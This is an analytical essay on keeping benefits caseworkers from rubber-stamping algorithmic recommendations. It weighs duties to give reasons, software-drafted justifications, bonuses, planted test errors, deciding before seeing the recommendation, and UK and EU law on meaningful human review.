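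Reviewers can see the reasons a benefits caseworker writes, but not her reading of the file. If she has a fixed number of minutes for each file, the distortion is likely to be worse than in this example, because time spent polishing the reasons reduces the time for reading. If a tribunal became stricter, caseworkers could respond by writing longer decision letters while knowing less about each claim.

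The result about giving up applies most directly where reviewers look only at overrides. The recommendation then corresponds to the status quo, and the override to the new regulation that needs approval. A caseworker who has found the employer's letter may decide that defending an override would take too much work and sign the refusal. Strict review of overrides can therefore reduce both the number of correct overrides and the value of reading the evidence.

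Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish two problems that review might solve. An agency may put in too little effort ("slack") or pursue aims that differ from society's ("drift"). When slack is the main problem, it helps to have an overseer who is harder to satisfy than the public would be, as long as the agency does not give up. When drift is the main problem, review helps only by deterring regulation, and society would do at least as well by either abolishing the review or banning the regulation.

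Harmful deference is a form of slack, in which officials put in too little effort, so the theory favours strict review of decisions to accept a recommendation without examining the evidence. It gives less reason to expect such review to help in an office that refuses too many claims because its managers want to save money. Requiring better reasons would do little to change that goal.

The model also suggests that a duty to give reasons would work better if overseers were better informed and disclosure were easier. Forcing agencies to disclose their work would not help, because in the model they have no wish to hide it. A benefits office could give its reviewers the file along with the reasons, and let caseworkers highlight the passage they relied on instead of describing it.

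### Judges who wrote before they decided

Experiments with serving Chinese judges suggest that writing down reasons can change the writer's judgement, whereas the models treat it only as a burden. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) exposed judges to a stimulus designed to give them negative feelings towards a defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding the case, while others decided straight away. The stimulus affected the judges who wrote first significantly less.

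In a second study, Liu replaced the writing with a compulsory period of deliberation and found a similar effect. Writing may have helped mainly by slowing the judges down. If so, a ministry could get some of the benefit without anyone having to write or review a justification.

A delay could also make reading worthwhile for a caseworker. Suppose her screen stays locked for six minutes after she opens a file, and she loses 4 units of time whatever she does. If reading during the wait takes only 2 further units of concentration, she gains by reading, since it saves her 4. The public would bear 6 units per file, compared with 11 under the duty to write. But if she can answer emails or open another claim during the wait, reading displaces that work and again takes 6 units of effort. And if only 1% of recommendations were wrong, reading would save her just 0.8 units, so she would wait without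 reading while the queue grew.

Liu's results concern bias against a person, which is a different problem from officials not reading the file. A judge who has the facts of a case can reconsider them while writing, but a caseworker who has not opened the file has little to reconsider except the recommendation, and writing about it might even strengthen her belief in it. The experiments give stronger support for the view that writing reasons helps officials use evidence than for the view that it makes them look for it.

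Liu's judges wrote their justifications before they decided. An official who clicks "refuse" and then fills in a box is explaining a choice she has already made, and the study doesn't show that this has the same effect.

In a third study, Liu examined what happens when judges delegate the writing of reasons, much as some judges have their clerks draft opinions. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases, possibly because a judge who expects someone else to supply the arguments feels less need to test them. Offices that plan to have software draft their reasons could see the same effect.

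### Reasons drafted by software

Software can remove the difference between blind and informed reasons. Suppose a program drafts a justification for every acceptance, which the caseworker approves in one minute whether or not she has read the file. If the reviewer cannot tell which drafts she checked, k_b and k_e are both 1. If she still has to write reasons for an override herself, at 5 units, reading is worth

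0.04 × (100 + 1 − 5) = 3.84,

slightly less than the 4 units it was worth without any duty. The office would have a complete set of well-written reasons and no more knowledge of its files.

Another Home Office tool worked in a similar way without a language model. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, described in the same Privacy International complaint, helped officials review every three months whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, and filled in information on the form that recorded the outcome. The prepared wording indicated that the tool had already considered whether the monitoring was proportionate.

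The tool had forms for keeping either device and for moving someone from a tag to a handheld tracker, but none for ending the monitoring. An official who thought a person should not be tracked at all would have had to find her own way to record and defend that decision, without clear guidance from the training materials.

Quality checks may have discouraged leniency too. Privacy International infers from the training materials that a check could send a case back for changes if the official had moved someone off an ankle tag, but that an official who kept the tag received only a report with feedback. In the model's terms, only the decision to move someone off a tag carried a risk of rejection.

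Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, officials completed 1,768 reviews. They kept the ankle tag in 1,542 cases, switched to a handheld device in 210, and ended monitoring in 16, or 0.9%. One would expect this pattern if the form steered officials, but the pattern does not prove that it did, because many of the people may have met the criteria for continued monitoring and there is no comparison with reviews done without the tool.

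The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that refers to a recommendation from an automated support tool.

Drafting software is not necessarily harmful. If a draft quoted the employer's letter beside the recommendation to refuse, it might cut the effort of checking from 6 units to 1, and the caseworker would check even if she did not have to write a justification. A draft that only defends the recommendation spares her the writing but does not make checking easier.

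This remedy can fail if the drafting program misreads the same document the algorithm misread, or never receives it. The draft will then sound certain but be wrong, and the caseworker will have even less reason to look further. A ministry could ask her to mark the passages that support her decision before the program turns them into prose. She would still be spared the writing, but would find it hard to mark the passages without opening the file.

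### Boilerplate, selective reading and terse reasons

The most common objection to requiring written reasons is that officials will paste in stock phrases. IPIC's users often chose "not listed", which suggests that people choose the easiest acceptable answer, although those users were explaining rejections. Stock phrases defeat the requirement only when reviewers grow used to them. In the example, reviewers recognise half of the blind justifications they read. If that share fell below a quarter, the caseworker would go back to accepting recommendations without examining the evidence.

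Some boilerplate is also accurate. When 95% of recommendations are right and most claims depend on the same few rules, caseworkers who examine the evidence will often give similar reasons. A reviewer who rejects every repeated phrase would punish careful caseworkers along with careless ones, which raises k_e and narrows the gap that makes the duty effective.

Rationalisation is harder to deal with, because the official does open the file. She looks only for something that supports the recommendation, quotes it and stops. Suppose this search takes 1 unit of effort, catches 10% of errors and lets her write reasons that look informed. The table compares her options at an error rate of 5%, assuming that blind reasons take her 12 units of effort and the others take 5.

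| What she does | Her expected loss per file | Public's loss per file |
|---|---|---|
| Gives blind reasons | 17 | – |
| Searches for support and writes | 10.5 | 28.5 |
| Reads the whole file and writes | 12 | 16 |

The official searches selectively. The public loses 28.5 units per file, up from 25 before written justifications were required, because it now bears the effort of searching and writing, which prevent few errors. The requirement makes decisions look better supported than they are, which may also persuade some claimants not to appeal.

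Reviewers can stop this only by opening the file themselves. If they read one justification in ten and the caseworker still loses 200 for a rejection, catching only about one selective justification in 13 would be enough to make reading the whole file her best choice. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, they would have to catch more than one in five.

Officials who have read everything may still write as little as possible, because every sentence gives a tribunal something to find fault with. Suppose a caseworker considers a reversal as bad as 200 minutes of extra work, and tribunals reverse 3% of decisions with detailed reasons but only 1% of those with terse ones. If detailed reasons take her 5 minutes to write, the expected reversals add the equivalent of 6 more, for a total of 11. If terse reasons take 2 minutes, the expected reversals add only 2, for a total of 4. Careful and careless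 caseworkers would both write a single line, and the reviewer could no longer tell them apart.

This seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's finding that agencies have no reason to hide their work. In their model, visible effort always improves a regulation, so it always counts in the agency's favour, whereas detailed reasons can also reveal a mistake. If reviewers in the example read one justification in ten, they would have to send back more than a third of the terse ones they read to make detail the better choice.

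A more specific question would help with all of these problems. The form could ask the caseworker for the strongest evidence in the file against the recommendation, instead of asking why she accepted it. She could answer "none", which is short and will often be true. But a reviewer who found the employer's letter in the file would know that answer was wrong, and a caseworker who had looked only for supporting evidence couldn't be sure what to write.

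## Bonuses, planted errors, the order of steps and legal tests of review

A ministry can try to get caseworkers to read files without demanding written reasons. It can pay them for examining cases, plant errors in their work to see who catches them, or hide the recommendation until they have reached their own view. Legislators can also require human review to be meaningful and leave the ministry to work out how.

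### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for anyone who solves a case independently and gets it right. In the accept-or-solve model, where γ + β is what the official has at stake and λ is the effort of solving the case, the bonus adds θ·P_H to the expected value of solving. She now accepts the recommendation if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The fraction disappears when

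θ = λ/P_H,

and she then accepts only if the algorithm is at least as accurate as she is. On average the bonus exactly repays her effort, because she receives λ/P_H with probability P_H. If she is right 85% of the time and solving a case takes 6 units of effort, the bonus is 6/0.85, or about 7.1.

That bonus is slightly too large if her effort is also a burden on the public. With 500 at stake, 6 units of effort are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by at least 1.2 percentage points, but with this bonus she would solve cases even for a gain of a tenth of a point. If the bonus only moves money from the ministry to the official, the better formula is λ·(1 − s/S)/P_H, which gives about 5.6.

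Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with an AI's answer and a confidence level. Participants could accept the answer or choose to solve the image themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared. One group of 60 earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. The third also earned 3p, with a bonus of 6p for solving, but only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%. The researchers chose these amounts to keep the maximum payout at £1.80 in every group rather than calculating them from the formula.

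| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms humans | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
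| Accuracy where they perform equally | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

Both bonuses made people accept fewer answers outright. In the targeted group, participants accepted 10% of answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it was not.

The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weaker than it looks. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but their tests seem to treat each group of 60 people as much larger than it was. The overall gain was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain on images where humans do better was a quarter of one. In groups this small, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also rose by 1.3 percentage points on the images where the researchers offered the bonus and by 1.0 points on the others, although they argue that it rose only where they offered the bonus.

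The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Participants in that group reported a higher mental load, which accounted for about a quarter of the fall in the number of images they completed. The slowdown would matter in an office with a backlog, because the targeted group was the most accurate but produced the fewest correct answers. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one.

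Some participants admitted solving images only to collect the bonus, even when they already agreed with the AI. The rates in the table overstate this behaviour, because an independent answer can happen to match the AI's. But a benefits office would have a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the ministry pays the caseworker a bonus, θ, for each correct decision on a file she says she has examined. If she could not say so without reading the file, a bonus of about 2 would be enough, since reading is already worth 4 to her and takes 6. But she can tick the box without reading, accept the recommendation and collect the bonus on 95% of files. Reading would earn it on 99%, so it is worth her while only if 0.04·θ is at least 2, which requires a bonus of 50. The ministry is then paying for correct decisions again, and the bonus has to grow as the algorithm improves.

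Holstein and colleagues list fixed salaries among the obstacles to their scheme. A ministry could offer time instead of money by counting a file that needs close reading as two files towards a caseworker's target. If the ministry had accurate confidence scores, it could limit this credit to files scoring between 92.5% and 98.5%, which the caseworker would otherwise leave unread even though the public would want her to read them. She could still claim the credit without reading them.

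### Errors that the ministry plants

In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the employer pays workers a bonus b for each planted error they correct, which avoids paying them for what the algorithm gets right. The employer turns a random share ρ of tasks into "sentinels", in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the right answer. Workers know how common sentinels are, but not which tasks are sentinels.

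Let e be the worker's effort, q(e) the chance of catching an error with that effort, c(e) the burden of making it, and μ(b) what the bonus is worth to the worker. The worker chooses e to maximise ρ·μ(b)·q(e) − c(e), and so adds effort until

ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is what the worker gains from a little more effort, and the right side is the burden of that extra effort. The algorithm's error rate p appears on neither side. For example, if q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the worker's effort is ρ·μ(b), whether the algorithm errs in one case in 20 or one in 20,000.

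Suppose the ministry plants errors in 2% of the caseworker's files. She also has her own stake of 100 in the real errors, so she reads if

0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 0.8 × b ≥ 6,

which requires a bonus of 130 for each planted error she catches. The ministry would pay an average of 2.1 per file. If only 0.1% of ordinary recommendations were wrong, the bonus would have to be 370 and the average payment 5.9. Rewarding every correct decision would cost about 7,400 per file at that error rate.

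The scheme, like a duty to write justifications, can make officials read files that are not worth reading, for example when the error rate is 1%. The ministry therefore needs to know the real error rate before it decides how much to reward officials for catching artificial errors.

Planted errors also measure whether caseworkers examine the evidence, which acceptance rates and computer logs cannot do. Over 1,000 files, a caseworker who reads everything would catch about 16 of the 20 planted errors, and one who reads nothing would catch none. Even five planted errors would be a useful test, because a caseworker who reads everything has less than one chance in 3,000 of missing them all.

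Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only on simulated workers. In one simulation, based on an American opinion survey, they combined it with a method for choosing which answers to have people label. The combination reached a given precision with about 80% less money than the alternatives. It still did better when the workers responded only about half as strongly to bonuses as the employer expected. The simulated workers adjusted their effort to the bonus by formula, so the results don't show that people would do the same.

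Using the scheme on benefit claims would require files with known answers. The ministry could alter correct recommendations to plant as many errors as it wants, or reuse old files in which the algorithm made a real mistake that was later corrected. Yin and colleagues prefer real mistakes because nothing in the AI's output distinguishes them from ordinary work. In a benefits office, however, most known mistakes would be those that claimants successfully appealed. Errors that nobody contested, which may be the hardest to spot, would be missing.

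Dates, outdated forms or familiar names may also reveal that a file is old. If the caseworker could recognise every planted error at a glance, she would correct those and leave the other files unread. The harm is smaller if she is less certain which files are tests. The probability she assigns to an ordinary-looking file being a test then replaces ρ in the condition. When Yin and colleagues cut that probability by a fifth, their method performed somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. They add that where finding an error takes much more work than correcting it, planted errors need not closely resemble natural ones, as long as finding the planted ones still takes the usual reading. The employer's letter meets both conditions.

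The test must not harm applicants. If the ministry planted 20 wrong refusals among live claims, a careful caseworker would miss about four, and those households would lose money unless someone stopped the decisions in time. Using closed files avoids this danger. Reading 20 of them takes the caseworker 120 units of effort and helps no current claimant, but that is small compared with the 20,000 units the public gains when she reads 1,000 files at an error rate of 5%. Someone also has to prepare the files, remove or update identifying details and make sure that no payment or letter goes out.

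### Deciding before the recommendation appears

Accepting a recommendation takes no effort only because it is already on the screen when the caseworker decides. An office could require her to record her own decision before seeing the recommendation, then let her keep or change it.

This rule achieves little by itself, because she could enter "pay" on every file, wait for the recommendation and adopt it with one extra click. For the rule to work, her first answer has to matter to her. Suppose she can guess correctly 70% of the time by glancing at the form, while reading the file without a recommendation takes 9 units of effort and makes her right 92% of the time. If a wrong first answer were as bad for her as a wrong decision is now, reading would be worth 22 units to her, well above the effort. This incentive does not shrink as the algorithm improves, because she is comparing reading with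 guessing.

The official may also learn to predict the algorithm. If she notices that it refuses every claim where the income register lists a job, she can check the register and enter the same answer. She would then be right 95% of the time, more often than if she read the file, so scoring her first answers would reward her for imitating the algorithm. The rule therefore works best where officials cannot easily predict the recommendation.

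If she does read the files, and her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's, they will disagree on about 122 of 1,000. She is right on 46 of these and the algorithm on 76. If she spends 6 more units on each disagreement and settles nine in ten correctly, the office makes about 16 wrong decisions, including four where she and the algorithm agreed and were both wrong. The table compares this with her other ways of working.

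| How she works | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Effort per file | Public's loss per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts unread | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Reads with the recommendation visible | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Decides first, then reviews disagreements | 16 | 9.7 | 17.8 |
| Decides first and never changes her mind | 80 | 9 | 49 |

Requiring an official to decide before she sees the recommendation is better for the public than letting her accept it without reading the file. It is worse than ordinary checking, if the ministry has another way to make her check. Deciding first also prevents her from using the recommendation to choose which files deserve attention. If she becomes attached to her first answer, she does more harm than if she had never opened the file.

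Experiments suggest both a benefit and a danger in having people decide before they see an AI's suggestion. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can rely on an AI. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Together they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This combined result does not isolate the effect of deciding first, which Fogliato and colleagues tested in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if people defend an answer once they have given it.

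Holstein and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who found less brain activity in people who used AI from the start than in those who first worked alone. That study concerned essay writing, and measuring brain activity is a poor substitute for measuring whether decisions are correct. Officials who first form an independent judgement may also still abandon it, as the pathologists who dropped correct assessments did.

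A recorded first answer also changes who can be blamed. If the caseworker entered "pay", switched after seeing a recommendation to refuse, and the refusal proved wrong, the record would show that she had the right answer at first, and she could less easily blame the recommendation. Whether this makes her examine the disagreement or stick to her first answer depends on which mistake her managers treat more harshly.

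Using this procedure on a random tenth of files would take about one unit of effort per file, averaged over the whole queue. It would let the ministry estimate how often the algorithm is wrong and keep caseworkers in practice. It would not make them read the other nine tenths, because they can see which files come with a recommendation. Planted errors are better at getting caseworkers to read those files, since any file might contain one.

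### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, gave an example in its 2021 response to the government consultation *Data: a new direction*. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had argued that grades from its statistical model were not solely automated because teachers had supplied some of the inputs. Nearly every system uses some information that people produced, so on this reading the article would cover almost nothing. The charity wanted the law to treat a decision as automated whenever the official rubber-stamps a score.

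In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under this test, the outcome depends on how much the person relied on the score, even if that person signed the final decision. The judgment does not bind British courts.

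Regulators had already tried to describe genuine review. The UK's ICO said in guidance on the older law that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation. They must weigh up and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it. When someone exercises the right to human intervention after an automated decision, European guidance quoted by the ICO calls for a "thorough assessment" by a person who can change the outcome.

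The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 for the UK. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules date from 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Organisations may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which a disability benefits office would use. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

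The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. Its draft impact assessment of May 2026 noted evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.

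The benefits caseworker has authority, discretion and competence, but she still leaves files unread because reading them isn't worth the effort to her. A test of what officials are able to do would miss this. A test of what they routinely do could fail even a caseworker who read every file, because she would still accept 96% of recommendations. The Act requires much less human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These count as entirely automated only if nobody had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so an official can keep a decision out of that category by approving it without reading the file.

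The new safeguards may even encourage nominal review. They apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the easiest way for a ministry to avoid them is to have someone sign each decision. If a caseworker signs a refusal without reading it and the ministry calls this human review, the claimant keeps any ordinary right of appeal but loses the additional rights to information and intervention, unless a regulator or court finds that the review was a formality.

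Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses oversight more directly. It requires designers of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements do not yet apply to benefits systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the oversight duties did not change.

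In the checking model, Article 14 could lower c by making output easier to interpret, or raise q by making errors easier to recognise and correct. Awareness of automation bias would not help a caseworker whose deference is rational. The article also does not change her stake, s.

Data protection law has the same gap, because its duties fall on the organisation. Penalties can be severe, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. But a fine, like liability, affects the caseworker only through the ministry's response, and the ministry might just tell her to override a few more recommendations so that its statistics look better. The right to contest a decision could give her more of a personal stake, but under the UK Act it does not cover decisions that count as hers.

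### Choosing for salaried officials

The four approaches differ in how much they cost, but also in what the ministry has to find out.

| Approach | Main cost | What the ministry must observe | Fit with salaried officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for examining | Payments on nearly every file | Whether decisions are right and whether examination was real | Poor |
| Planted errors | Preparing and reading test files | Whether officials catch errors it already knows about | Good, if the consequences are not financial |
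| Deciding first | About 10 units of effort per file instead of 6 | First answers and whether they are right | Good for a sample of files |
| Legal test | Compliance, and fines for breaches | Whether review is meaningful, with no agreed measure | Indirect, since it binds the ministry |

A bonus is the hardest of these measures to run, because the ministry must establish the right answer in ordinary cases, which is the work it pays caseworkers to do. With planted errors, it already has the answers. In public service, the difficulty of establishing the right answer matters more than the size of the payments, since most ministries could not pay large bonuses even if they knew whom to reward.

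Planted errors can work without financial incentives. In the example, missing one has to be about as unwelcome to the caseworker as 130 minutes of work. The ministry could require anyone who misses a planted error to reread the last 22 files she accepted, with a supervisor present, which would take 132 minutes and also uncover some real mistakes. A careful caseworker would still miss about four planted errors in every 1,000 files and spend some 530 minutes rereading. That is a noticeable burden on someone who has done nothing wrong, so a fairer rule would require rereading only after she had missed several in a row. The penalty for each run of misses would then have to be larger to give her the same reason to read.

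The tests would have an effect only if staff knew about them, and staff may resent being tested. Managers could also misuse the results, for example by ranking caseworkers on a handful of planted errors when luck explains most of the difference. Results from enough files, though, would give the ICO or a court direct evidence of whether human review in that office catches mistakes.
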